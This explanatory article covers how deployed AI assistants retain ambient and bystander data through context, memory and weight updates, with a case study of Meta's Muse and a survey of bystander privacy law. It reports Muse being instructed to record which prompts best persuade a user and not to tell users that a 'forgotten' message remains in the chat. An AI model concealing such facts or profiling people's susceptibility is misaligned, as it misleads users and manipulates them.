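# Unintended Learning in Deployed AI Systems: How to Find and Limit What They Pick Up from Ambient Data

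## What it means for a deployed system to learn something unplanned

For most of the history of machine learning, a developer trained a model, tested it, fixed its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and released it, and every user got the same model. Fewer products work this way each year. Assistants now keep notes about the people who use them, and a few systems continue training after release. Both kinds of system draw on ambient data, which is whatever a system takes in around its task, such as background speech, other people's messages, faces in view or a user's irritation at a bad answer. Some of this data concerns bystanders, people whose data enters a system they did not choose to use.

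Unintended learning is any lasting change in what a deployed system knows, can do or tends to do that its developer did not specify. Usually the system's memory or training process works as the developer intended, but on data the developer had not considered.

Suppose Marta asks her home assistant, a speaker with a microphone and access to the family calendar, to find an evening next week for dinner. Her friend Paul says from the sofa that Tuesday is no good because he has dialysis on Tuesdays. The assistant only needs to know that Tuesday is out, but Paul's remark also reveals that he has kidney disease.

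Software turns the speech into text and places it in the model's context window, the stretch of text that the model reads to produce a reply. The model proposes Wednesday. If the session ends there and nothing has copied the text, the same model will have no information about Paul when Marta opens a new session. For the system to retain the information about his illness, some component has to store it. Most likely, the assistant creates a calendar entry with the note "not Tuesdays, Paul has dialysis" and reads that entry again next month. A memory feature might also save a line about Paul in its own file. Or the company might keep the transcript, put it into a training set, run the training and ship the changed weights. Any of those last steps can fail, and even if they all succeed, the training has to change the weights enough for the model to reproduce the detail.

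### Where learning can persist

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release by where the change is stored. In the context window, information builds up over the turns of a conversation, alters the replies, and disappears when the session closes. In stored memory, meaning text or records outside the weights, the system saves information that it can read in later sessions. In the weights, further training changes the model itself, and the change affects every later session that uses those weights.

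In their notation, the system has an internal state *z*ₛ,ₜ after turn *t* of session *s*. It draws its output from *p*(· | *z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*), a probability distribution that depends on that state and the current input *x*. The state includes earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights, and it changes with each new input, each output and any feedback. So Marta can ask the same question in March and in June and get different answers, even though nobody at the company has changed the product.

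A system is frozen if *z* never changes, so that its output depends on *x* alone, for every user and on every date. This condition is stricter than frozen weights, and product descriptions can easily confuse the two. A chatbot with fixed weights still adapts within each conversation, and across conversations if it has a memory feature. A builder who says that "the model is frozen" has ruled out only the weights as a place where information about Paul's dialysis could end up.

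The difference matters for safety testing because a test on the released version describes later behaviour only if the system's state does not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should follow a system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it keeps learning. This proposal falls under monitoring.

One complication in drawing up an inventory is how widely learned information can spread. Stored memory and weight updates can each belong to a single user or feed one central system. A note about Paul in Marta's own memory file can surface in her kitchen, but if the same note is in a store that many customers share, or in weights that serve all of them, it could in principle surface for any of them.

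Where a system stores what it learns does not fully determine how long it keeps it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight updating methods on one open model with eight billion weights. One method changes the weights for each input and then resets them, so nothing carries over. Another leaves the weights alone and keeps rewriting the model's standing instructions. It raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain once the rewriting moved on to biology. Text that lasts beyond a session can therefore still be lost in the next rewrite, so an inventory should record what overwrites each storage place and when.

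### Facts, capabilities and propensities

Suppose the assistant has been running in Marta's house for a year. It may have learned that Paul is on dialysis. It may also have become good at inferring illnesses from calendars. A four-hour block three times a week, always at the same clinic's address, is a strong hint even if no one names the treatment. And it may have started regularly asking guests about their health. The assistant could have learned any one of these things without the others.

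A capability is what a system can do if asked or prompted well, and a propensity is what it tends to do, such as refusing, flattering or asking questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues combine the two into a "behavioural profile", a compressed description of how a system acts over a wide range of inputs. They leave facts out of the profile. A memorized password or a customer's billing record matters in only a few situations, so an average over general behaviour will not reveal it. They also separate out affordances, the tools and permissions that a deployment gives the system. An assistant that can send email can do more harm with Paul's diagnosis than one that can only read out the calendar, even if both hold the same note.

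Facts, capabilities and propensities each call for a different test. To find a fact, the tester has to look for that specific fact, or for an invented one planted in advance, because standard benchmarks are unlikely to cover it. To find a capability, the tester has to try hard, with good prompts and several attempts, because one failure may only mean that the question was badly put. To find a propensity, the tester has to run many ordinary conversations without trying to elicit the behaviour, and count how often it appears.

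The result of one test can also mislead about the result of another. An assistant that politely declines to discuss anyone's health shows a reassuring propensity, but the dialysis note may still be in its memory. A different phrasing of the request, or another program with access to the same memory file, may reveal it.

Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing facts from skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* trained a model on tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, with 500 examples for each. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. It used the model's previous version as a teacher, which keeps the new version's behavior close to the old one's. The study then trained the model on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and tested it on a separate set of unchanged facts to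 see whether the updates did damage. Methods that rely on such a teacher struggled to replace outdated facts, while reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a score, adapted best. A good result on retaining skills would therefore have been a poor guide to how the same method handles facts. The study covers intended learning in a single fairly small model, and the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere.

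### How a weight update works

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training measures the error in these probabilities, usually with the prediction loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9.

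The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry states how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ is the weights, L the loss, ∇L the gradient and η the step size. The program repeats this update over many batches of examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a model that has already finished its main training, generally with a much smaller and more specialized set of texts.

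At the model's output, the push toward the correct token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that token. A routine word with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while the word "dialysis" in Paul's remark, with a probability of 0.001, gets a push of 0.999, about twenty times as much. Names, diagnoses and phone numbers are hard to predict, so they tend to produce the strongest corrections. The model may still not retain a single mention, because the program averages each step over many examples, the steps are small, and later examples can undo earlier ones, so how much it retains has to be measured.

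Developers of assistants often compute the loss only on the answer. Each training example then consists of a prompt (the conversation in Marta's living room) and a reply ("Wednesday at seven suits you both"), and the loss sums −log *p* over the tokens of the reply. Because "dialysis" is in the prompt, it adds no term to the loss, and the model isn't directly trained to reproduce it. This reduces unintended learning but doesn't eliminate it. If the reply repeats the detail, the loss includes it. Either way, the gradient still passes through the computations the model used to read the prompt, so training can change how the model handles anything in the prompt that helps predict the reply.

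With an adapter, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, often for one user or one task. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common design, the additions to a large grid of weights come from multiplying two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin grids of width eight hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Adapters take little compute to train and are easy to store separately, and an operator can delete one without changing the original model. Training still uses the same loss and gradient. A small adapter can store fewer details, but nothing in its design determines which ones it stores.

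Reinforcement learning replaces the correct text with a score, called the reward. In one variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several replies to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the assistant drafts four replies to Marta, and the grader gives 1 to the two that find a workable evening and 0 to the others. The average is 0.5, so each successful reply gets a push of +0.5 and each failed one gets −0.5 (before the rescaling that GRPO usually applies). If one of the successful replies also wished Paul well with his treatment, that sentence gets the same upward push as the part about Wednesday, because the reward applies to the whole reply. If such sentences appear more often in successful replies than in failed ones, for whatever reason, the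 model learns to produce them more often.

Such side effects occur in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model whose training rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality and which began to mention goblins more often as a result, presumably without anyone intending it.

None of the quantities in these procedures records who spoke a sentence, whether that person agreed to its use, or whether the task needed it. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and the reward measures whatever the grader scores. GRPO also penalizes moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which limits how much the model changes but doesn't control what it learns. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning about Paul's illness has to add that restriction, for instance by removing the sentence before training or changing the training procedure. Stored memory is easier to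 restrict because its builder can write a plain-language rule against saving guests' health details, then read the saved notes to see whether the system followed it. Weights don't contain a readable list of what the model has learned.

### Which forms are in use in late 2026

Every chatbot that can hold a conversation adapts within its context window. Stored memory is now nearly as common. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how memory in ChatGPT has changed. The first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user's request to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process that goes through past chats and writes memories without any such request. A more capable version followed on 4 June 2026, at first for paying users in the United States, with free accounts to come. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free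 tier*, picked out the extension to free accounts as the main news. OpenAI speaks of hundreds of millions of users.

For bystanders, the important change is from saving information on request to collecting it in the background. Under the 2024 design, someone would normally have had to ask the system to remember Paul's dialysis. A process that collects context from ordinary conversation can save it just because someone mentioned it. One of OpenAI's examples of a preference worth keeping is "don't bring up Stan again", which the system can follow in later chats only if it keeps some record of Stan.

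Other large products work similarly. Google's Gemini recalls details from past conversations, and in November 2026 it gained a page where users can see, edit and delete what it remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback through a feature called auto memory (Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*).

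Continual learning in the weights is still rare, partly because retraining all of a model's weights is often too expensive to do frequently. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such learning as under research, in contrast to context and memory features "already in wide use". One exception is the coding editor Cursor, which trains on its users' live reactions. The start-up Engram wants to make weight-level learning a product. *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Engram's ambition to put a team's knowledge directly into the weights, so that the model knows a company the way an employee of several years would. At the end of August 2026, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* still listed Engram's work with Microsoft 365 as a pilot.

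Buyers cannot tell from marketing language which form of learning a product uses, so they have to ask the vendor. Noeri's home page, *The plural of intelligence*, promises businesses AIs that "keep learning from real work" and mentions improvements to skills, tools, orchestration and models. Some of those are changes to the text and code around a model, and others could be changes to its weights.

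The rarity also depends on the definition used. Pacchiardi and colleagues count only continuous, automatic adaptation, which excludes the new versions that providers release from time to time. If a provider trains its next version on logged conversations, Paul's remark can still reach the weights of a product that does no continual learning, though it takes some months longer.

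## Listing what the system keeps and whose data it is

Paul's remark about dialysis could end up in a calendar entry, a memory file, a transcript and a training set, and deleting it from one of them leaves it in the others. So the builder's first job is to draw up a retention inventory, which lists every route by which an input can become lasting state. For each route, the builder records what enters, in what form the system keeps it, how long it stays, whom it describes, who can read it, whether it is used for training and how to delete it.

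"Whom it describes" is easy to get wrong, because databases usually file a record under the account that produced it. Paul has no account, and his illness is recorded in Marta's files, so searching for him by account holder would not find it. Each entry should therefore name both the account holder and the people the data is about.

Anything the system derives from other data needs its own entry. If a program summarizes each day's transcripts and the company deletes the transcripts after thirty days, the summaries may still exist a year later.

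A builder can draft most of the inventory from the code and settings. To check it, they can say an invented sentence to the product, wait a day for any scheduled jobs to run, and search every store for traces of it. Large companies automate part of this work. Meta's *scaling privacy infrastructure for genai product innovation* (2025) describes scanners that tag relevant data as it arrives, and lineage tracking, which keeps a live map of where data came from, where it went and how other systems use it. The map helps keep the inventory current as engineers add features. These tools probably work better for copied data than for inferences, since a scanner can detect a phone number more easily than it can detect that "keep dinner low in potassium" suggests someone may have a kidney problem.

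### Muse as a worked example

Muse is a personal assistant that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can use a person's everyday apps, send email, book travel and keep working after the person closes the app. Each user's Muse runs in Meta's cloud on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) describes Meta's internal instructions for Muse, which had about 4 million users at the time. Every hour, Muse updates pages on the user and on people who come up in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages cover how the user met these people, what they have in common, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within the group. Muse also infers goals the user has never stated and notes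 which kinds of prompt work on that user. The instructions give the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Muse analyses the day's conversations every night.

Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED, lists the headings of a typical page: Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening, which covers ways to improve the relationship, such as conversation starters. Muse keeps pages on family, partners, friends, colleagues and even people the user only follows. Meta tells it to rely only on the available evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a missing one.

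If Marta used Muse, Paul's page could list his dialysis under Facts and suggest under Strengthening that she ask how the treatment is going. Pages like his could easily outnumber the pages on users. If each of the 4 million users mentions fifty people, Muse would keep 200 million pages about others, though many would be about the same people.

Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings, and the instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants Muse to do. They are weaker evidence of what Muse has written about any one person, which someone can check only by reading the pages.

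Meta argues that users are in control. They choose which accounts to connect and how much access to give, so they can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. They can disconnect a service at any time, opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, see everything Muse has done and plans to do, and tell it to forget specific things. Meta also keeps users' conversations and the data on their virtual machines away from its advertising systems. Users can browse and export Muse's files, including the internal instructions that TIME analysed, which is more than most assistants allow. Meta didn't hide that Muse stores information about other people. Its launch post advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations.

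Only the user has these controls, however. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". Marta decides what to share about Paul, who may not know that his page exists.

The table fills in the inventory for three of Muse's routes. "Ask" marks a question that an evaluator should put to Meta.

| | Original messages | Pages on users and other people | Shared lessons |
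|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Chats, and mail from connected accounts | Details from those messages, plus Muse's inferences | Observations from many users' interactions |
| Form | Full text | Text pages on the user's virtual machine | Observations without names or other identifying details |
| How long | Ask | Hourly updates; ask when old entries expire | Ask |
| Whom it describes | The user, correspondents and anyone they mention | The user and the people in the user's life | Users in general |
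| Who can read it | The user, Muse and, technically, Meta | The user, Muse and, technically, Meta | Meta; ask which staff and systems |
| Feeds training | Chats do by default, with an opt-out; ask about connected mail | Ask | Improves the product; ask whether this includes training, and whether the opt-out applies |
| Deletion | May survive a "forget" request | "Forget" request; ask what stops the next update from restoring the entry | Ask |

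The entry on training comes from *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), which points out that a user has to find the setting and turn it off.

Deletion should be tested separately. TIME found that when a user asks Muse to forget something, the message in which they shared it may remain in the chat, and that Meta instructs Muse not to tell them so. If the hourly update can still read that message, it might write the fact back onto the page. Meta may well have a safeguard against this, which a tester can check by telling Muse to forget a fact, waiting until the hourly and nightly jobs have run, and opening the page again.

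The launch version of Muse doesn't prevent Meta from reading users' data, so an evaluator should ask which staff may open a user's virtual machine, and when. Meta has promised a version called Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta couldn't read it. By early December there was no news of its release. This encryption would keep Meta's staff from reading Paul's page, but Marta's Muse would still read and update it. An evaluator should also ask how the new version will treat data that leaves the machine. The launch version sends out limited data for running the model and for telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is working), according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

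TIME and Meta describe the shared lessons differently. Under the instructions that TIME read, Muse agents on many virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying information. Meta's spokesperson said the company uses the de-identified lessons to improve the overall product and doesn't share them directly between machines. Both descriptions can be true if a lesson goes to Meta first and reaches other users in a later update. Either way, information leaves the user's machine, so the route belongs in the inventory.

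### Stores that inventories tend to miss

Inventories most often miss debugging logs, because engineers set them up to find faults and seldom think of them as part of the product's memory. Manifest, which makes a gateway that relays requests between AI agents and model providers, is unusually clear that its logs contain every message, system instruction and inline image, in full and unredacted. Logging is on by default for each newly connected agent, and the gateway keeps the logs outside its main database until a retention schedule deletes them. An inventory that lists only the tables in that database would leave out the most complete copy of the conversation.

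*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, adds users' feedback, backups, copies in test environments and the model itself to the list of places to look. A deleted file may remain in the backups, so the chapter recommends overwriting the storage or destroying the encryption key, which makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable. It also advises recording what the operator deleted, when, and who authorized it. That record should identify the deleted item by a number or category, because an entry such as "removed note on Paul's dialysis" creates another copy of the fact.

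Human review queues are easy to overlook because they often belong to a different team. According to Sheasha, Muse has separate safety models that inspect requests and responses. In any system with such checks, an operator may copy a flagged conversation into a queue for a person to read, and the copy can outlast the original. Some human review is needed because automatic filters make mistakes and someone has to investigate attacks. But in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and confidential computing (hardware that shields data even from the machine's operator) can support strong safety checks without regular human access. Appeals and incidents remain difficult, presumably because those are the cases where a person most needs to see the text.

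Caches and search indexes hold copies of data only to make lookups faster. An assistant that searches its notes by meaning usually turns each passage into a list of numbers and stores the list in an index, often with the passage itself. If the program deletes the note about Paul's illness but not its index entry, a search can still bring up the illness. The inventory should record how long each cache lasts and whether deleting the source also deletes the copy.

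Agents also write things for their own use. Muse can build tools, develop skills, write connectors to new services and schedule jobs. A scheduled job that moves any dinner planned for a Tuesday contains Paul's treatment day, even if nobody would think to look for personal data in code.

Privacy reviewers can miss shared lessons because they look for names and identifying details. "Short nudges work better after 10 PM" contains neither and reveals nothing about Marta in particular, but it could make an assistant better at influencing millions of people, perhaps because they are tired at that hour. Removing names takes out facts but can leave behind a capability and a propensity to use it. The inventory therefore needs to record what each kind of lesson helps the system do.

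### Writing a learning specification

After taking inventory of what the system keeps, the builder has to decide what it should keep. A learning specification is a short list of what the system may learn, what it must not learn and what remains undecided. Without one, reviewers have little basis for calling anything the system learned "unintended". Meta told Muse to write its hourly pages, so the pages themselves are intended learning, even if they surprise the people they describe. A reviewer who finds Paul's diagnosis on one of them can call it a fault only if someone has written down that it shouldn't be there.

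A specification for an assistant like Muse might contain these eight lines, which are an illustration and not Meta's policy:

1. May learn: preferences, plans and deadlines that the user states, until the user deletes them.
2. May learn: a practical limit on another person that a task requires, such as "not Tuesdays" or "no peanuts", without the reason, for 90 days after its last use.
3. May learn and share across users: how websites and connected services work, such as which booking form rejects hyphens.
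4. Must not learn: another person's health, religion, sexuality, debts or legal troubles, whether someone mentioned them or the assistant inferred them.
5. Must not relearn: anything the user has told it to forget, from any copy that remains.
6. Must not share across users: when or how people are easiest to persuade.
7. Undecided: goals the user has not stated. Until the product lead decides on 1 March, the assistant may suggest a goal but saves it only if the user agrees.
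8. Undecided: disputes and alliances among the user's friends. Until the same date, the assistant does not record them.

A tester should be able to check each line. "Respect the privacy of others" fails because two testers could read the same page and disagree. Meta's rule against invented details is easier to check, since a tester can compare a page with the messages behind it and count the unsupported entries. But the rule doesn't restrict true statements, so it would allow a page to mention Paul's illness. An undecided line needs an interim rule, a date and a person responsible, or the software's default settings will apply.

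Writing the lines down also reveals conflicts between them. Line 2 lets the assistant save "Paul: low potassium" for a dinner menu, but that diet hints at kidney disease, and line 4 forbids such hints. If line 4 takes priority, Marta has to repeat the restriction before every dinner, and she may forget. If line 2 takes priority, the assistant holds a health clue that it could combine with "not Tuesdays". One compromise is to save the restriction only when Marta asks, and to let the assistant read it only when planning a meal.

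Line 6 also has a drawback. Someone who wants to exercise more may welcome a reminder at the moment it works best, and lessons from other users could help a new user's assistant find that moment sooner. But Fried reports that Meta expects to make money from Muse by taking a small fee from transactions, so it would profit from nudges that end in a purchase. That is a reason to settle the rule before the data accumulates, though it isn't evidence that Meta uses the lessons to encourage purchases. Under the sample's rule, what the assistant learns about timing stays in the user's own files, where the user can see and delete it.

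Line 7 concerns the feature that Meta values most. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer: "Most people never say what they want." An assistant that waits for instructions would seldom help with the wishes Wang mentions, such as opening a bakery or spending more time with family. But an assistant that infers wishes can guess wrong, and a user who never sees the guess can't correct it. Asking the user first prevents most of these errors, but it means more interruptions and some awkward questions about wishes the user would rather have kept private.

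## What is owed to people who never chose the product

Marta accepted the terms of service when she set up her speaker, but Paul has never seen them. Her agreement can settle what the company does with her data, but not what it does with his.

*An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017) explains the problem with an example. Alice and Bob use the same email provider, and both have agreed to let it analyse their messages for targeted marketing. Alice sends Bob a message with detailed information about Carol. The provider stores and analyses the message and learns a good deal about Carol, who agreed to none of this. More consent from Alice or Bob wouldn't change Carol's position.

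Bob would also need protection if he used a different provider and had agreed to nothing. The study recommends that the law require consent from everyone in an exchange, and that writing to someone whose provider scans mail should not count as agreeing to the scan.

Paul is in Bob's position when he speaks in Marta's living room, and in Carol's when Marta tells the assistant about him the next day. A light or a spoken warning could alert him while he is visiting, but not once he is back home and Marta is talking about him, so his protection then depends entirely on what the system stores and learns.

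Researchers call this interdependent privacy, meaning that one person's action or inaction affects other people's privacy. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) compares it to a negative externality, the economic term for harm to someone outside a transaction. Here, Marta uses the speaker to set a dinner date, and Paul bears the risk that his diagnosis will turn up somewhere.

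### Data protection law in Europe and New Zealand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's closely related version protect anyone who can be identified from data, whether or not they are a customer. Paul therefore has rights against a company that holds his data, but few against Marta. The household exemption excludes purely personal or household activity from the law, so she may write "dialysis" in her calendar without asking him.

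The exemption ends sooner than many device owners probably expect. It generally stops applying when a wearer posts recordings publicly, according to *Smart glasses*, a compendium that CNIL, the French data protection authority, assembled for its G7 counterparts in June 2026. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Ryneš* (2014) that the exemption also did not cover a home security camera that filmed part of the street. In *Fairhurst v. Woodard* (2021), a British court ruled against a homeowner whose Ring cameras captured images and sound from a neighbour's property. Liu and colleagues note that the equipment could pick up sound from up to 20 metres away.

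The exemption also protects only the household. Under a recital to the GDPR, the law still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing, so the maker of Marta's speaker can't rely on her exemption.

How much the company owes Paul depends on its role. A controller decides why and how to process data. It needs a lawful basis, must inform people and must answer their requests for access or deletion. A processor acts on a controller's instructions and has narrower duties. The same company may be a processor when it stores Marta's calendar for her, but if it decides to train its own model on the entries, it becomes a controller for that training.

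Makers of home cameras often describe themselves as data processors and leave the remaining responsibilities to the owner. Liu and colleagues gathered privacy policies from about 100 smart-home brands, then read those of 20 leading doorbell and camera brands by hand and graded each on six points. All 20 earned a "Yes" on the four points that mainly concern owners, such as control over recordings and data security. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the device may capture bystanders' data, five did so partly and four didn't. The study's text describes the brands that mention this as "a minority", which doesn't match its table. No brand earned a "Yes" for giving bystanders a practical way to learn about the recording, object to it or seek redress. Eight earned a "Partial" and 12 a "No".

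Ten of the brands have clauses that pass the duty to the owner. Google Nest tells owners that they, "not Nest", must comply with the law and may need to display a notice for visitors. EZVIZ makes owners guarantee that they have the approval of anyone whose information they submit. These clauses can leave nobody responsible for asking the bystander, because the vendor assigns the job to the owner and the household exemption may free the owner from doing it. The study covers only English-language policies from major brands, and a policy is weak evidence of what a company's software does.

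Under the GDPR, a company can process personal data without consent if it has one of five other lawful bases: a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests. A company can't use its contract with a customer to justify processing a bystander's data, because the bystander isn't a party to it. Without consent, the company usually has to rely on legitimate interests. It must then identify a real and lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the bystander's interests, including what the bystander could reasonably expect.

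Saving "not Tuesdays" to plan a dinner would probably pass the legitimate interests test. Saving the guest's reason would probably fail the second step, necessity, because the assistant can find a date without it. It is harder to predict whether training on the guest's words would pass. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne declined to stop Meta from training models on adult users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. But people who post in public have more reason to expect reuse than a guest talking in someone's home.

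Health data has extra protection. A controller needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, and legitimate interests isn't on the list. In 2022, the Court of Justice also held that data revealing a sensitive fact indirectly can count as sensitive. A company might therefore need more than legitimate interests even to process "Paul: low potassium".

Another European rule, in the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before it stores or reads information on a connected device. But the consent comes from the device's user, so the rule protects Marta and not her guests. Paul has the right to see his data and to have the company erase it, but as the G7 compendium points out, people who don't know about a recording are unlikely to use these rights.

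New Zealand's law has a similar exception for personal use, but it does not apply if someone collects, uses or shares information in a way that would be "highly offensive", according to August 2026 guidance from the country's Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Relevant factors include how sensitive the information is, how vulnerable the person is, and whether someone wearing smart glasses hid the filming, for example by disabling the warning light. In most cases a person who objects to the glasses can only ask the wearer to stop, because the filming itself will probably be legal. The exception does not cover employers that give staff smart glasses for work. They must have a lawful purpose connected with their business, tell people what they collect, and avoid collecting it unfairly or too intrusively. The commissioner wants New Zealand to review whether the personal exception is still right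 for such devices.

### Recording and biometric law in the United States

The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. Twenty states have broad consumer privacy laws, according to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*, and their requirements differ. California lets companies collect, share and sell most personal data until the consumer objects, but a bystander who doesn't know which company has the data can't easily object.

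Recording laws help more, but they cover only sound. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant in the conversation agrees, so Marta's agreement is enough when she and Paul are talking. The Atlantic Council counts eleven states that require everyone's agreement. Even in the other states, if Marta leaves the room and her speaker records Paul talking to another guest, the recording may lack the consent of even one participant.

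Such recordings may not be rare. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports that a user has sued Meta, alleging that its AI glasses recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the trigger words. If he is right, even a careful wearer couldn't have warned the people nearby that they were being recorded.

Illinois has the strictest biometric privacy law in the United States. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Bystanders can sue too, because the act doesn't limit its protection to customers.

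It is often hard to decide whether a recording contains a biometric identifier at all. An ordinary sound file can hold Paul's voice without anyone having computed the measurements that distinguish him from other speakers. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's claims against Meta because the parties still disputed whether the company had obtained her voice recordings in a form that could identify her (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* describes the ruling). The Atlantic Council raises a related doubt about face data that never leaves a device, since legislators wrote most biometric laws with central databases in mind.

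Most silent video recorded in public places falls outside all of these laws. Lawmakers have begun to fill parts of this gap. New York has banned smart glasses from its courts, and a bill in Pennsylvania would require the glasses to show when they are recording.

Bystanders also face procedural obstacles in court. Lia (2026), in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat*, notes that courts still require plaintiffs in such cases to show disclosure of "highly offensive" information to have standing. This may be harder for a bystander, because someone who never saw the recording may not know what it shows. Lia also notes that companies can still get cases dismissed early by arguing that the plaintiff consented through a privacy policy. That argument should be weaker against a bystander, who accepted no policy.

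### *Bartone v. Meta*

The most prominent test of these laws began on 4 March 2026, when two buyers of Meta's AI glasses, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu, sued Meta and the eyewear company Luxottica in federal court in San Francisco. Their complaint relied on an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which had interviewed workers at Sama, a contractor that labelled footage for Meta in Kenya.

At first the case was mainly about advertising. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had sold the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending footage to people who watched it. Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 26 March, raised the number of named plaintiffs to nineteen and added claims for users as well as buyers. It alleges that workers saw people undressing, using the bathroom, having sex and handling financial documents, that Meta's face blurring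 doesn't work, and that workers who raised concerns lost their jobs. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which glasses left on a bedside table recorded the owner's partner, who had never consented.

On 31 August the plaintiffs expanded the case to include people who never bought or wore the glasses. Their central argument is that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data" (Hong, 2026, *'Feeding the beast'*). Meta disagrees with the allegations and says it will fight them. It told Hong that, like many other companies, it may review what people share with Meta AI to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

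The two sides therefore agree that people review some of the footage, but disagree about whether Meta disclosed this adequately and how well the filter works. The evidence on the filter is largely workers' accounts to journalists, which no court has tested. MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* found that the relevant section of Meta's privacy policy mentions trained reviewers but seems to cover only voice interactions, not images or video. So a wearer who read the whole policy could have missed the practice, and a bystander had no reason to read it.

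Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* reports that the court has since consolidated the case with related suits. The bystander class is only proposed, and no ruling on the merits had appeared by early December 2026.

### Permission to record and permission to train

Whatever the court decides, builders can avoid the mistake the bystanders describe. Someone who agrees to appear in a friend's video agrees to let the friend have it, not to let a company train a commercial model on it. Training benefits someone else, and its effects last longer. The friend can delete the video on request, but that doesn't undo changes training has already made to a model's weights.

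European regulators already treat collecting data separately from training on it. The G7 compendium notes that smart glasses didn't collect recordings primarily to improve AI models, so a company needs a legal ground for the new use. The UK regulator adds that the company must tell users about it. The compendium raises the same issues for people who appear in the recordings, but doesn't explain how a company should inform them.

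Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues proposed a similar household exception for email and phone calls. It would let Alice search her inbox for Bob's messages, or have his phone calls translated, without asking him. Alice would have to request the service herself, it couldn't affect Bob's rights disproportionately, and the provider couldn't use the content for other purposes. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the regulation they were assessing, but their test still works as a design rule. A system may use a bystander's words to do what the user asked, but this doesn't permit the company to use them for anything else.

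To apply this, a builder can attach three separate permissions to each item: to process it now, to keep it, and to train on it. Paul mentioned Tuesdays so that Marta could find a date, which justifies processing the remark and may justify keeping "not Tuesdays" for a while, but doesn't justify training on it. Permission to train should therefore be "no" by default for anything said by or about a bystander. The permissions need to stay with the data when a program copies or summarizes it, an idea the compendium calls "sticky policies". A single account-wide switch, like the training opt-out in Muse, can't do this because it records only the user's choice.

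### How wearers and bystanders see it

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far wearers and bystanders differ over camera glasses. They surveyed 525 people in mainland China, 232 as wearers and 293 as bystanders. Each person used seven-point scales to rate six scenes, including a travel video in the street, a party with friends, a hospital and a gym full of strangers. Both groups also said which information and protections they would offer or expect.

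Bystanders were more concerned than wearers on average (5.07 against 4.59). Bystanders were most concerned about recording in the gym (5.46), yet wearers rated the reasonableness of recording there slightly above neutral (4.17). Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Most often they would avoid the camera, while 26% to 51% would ask the wearer to stop.

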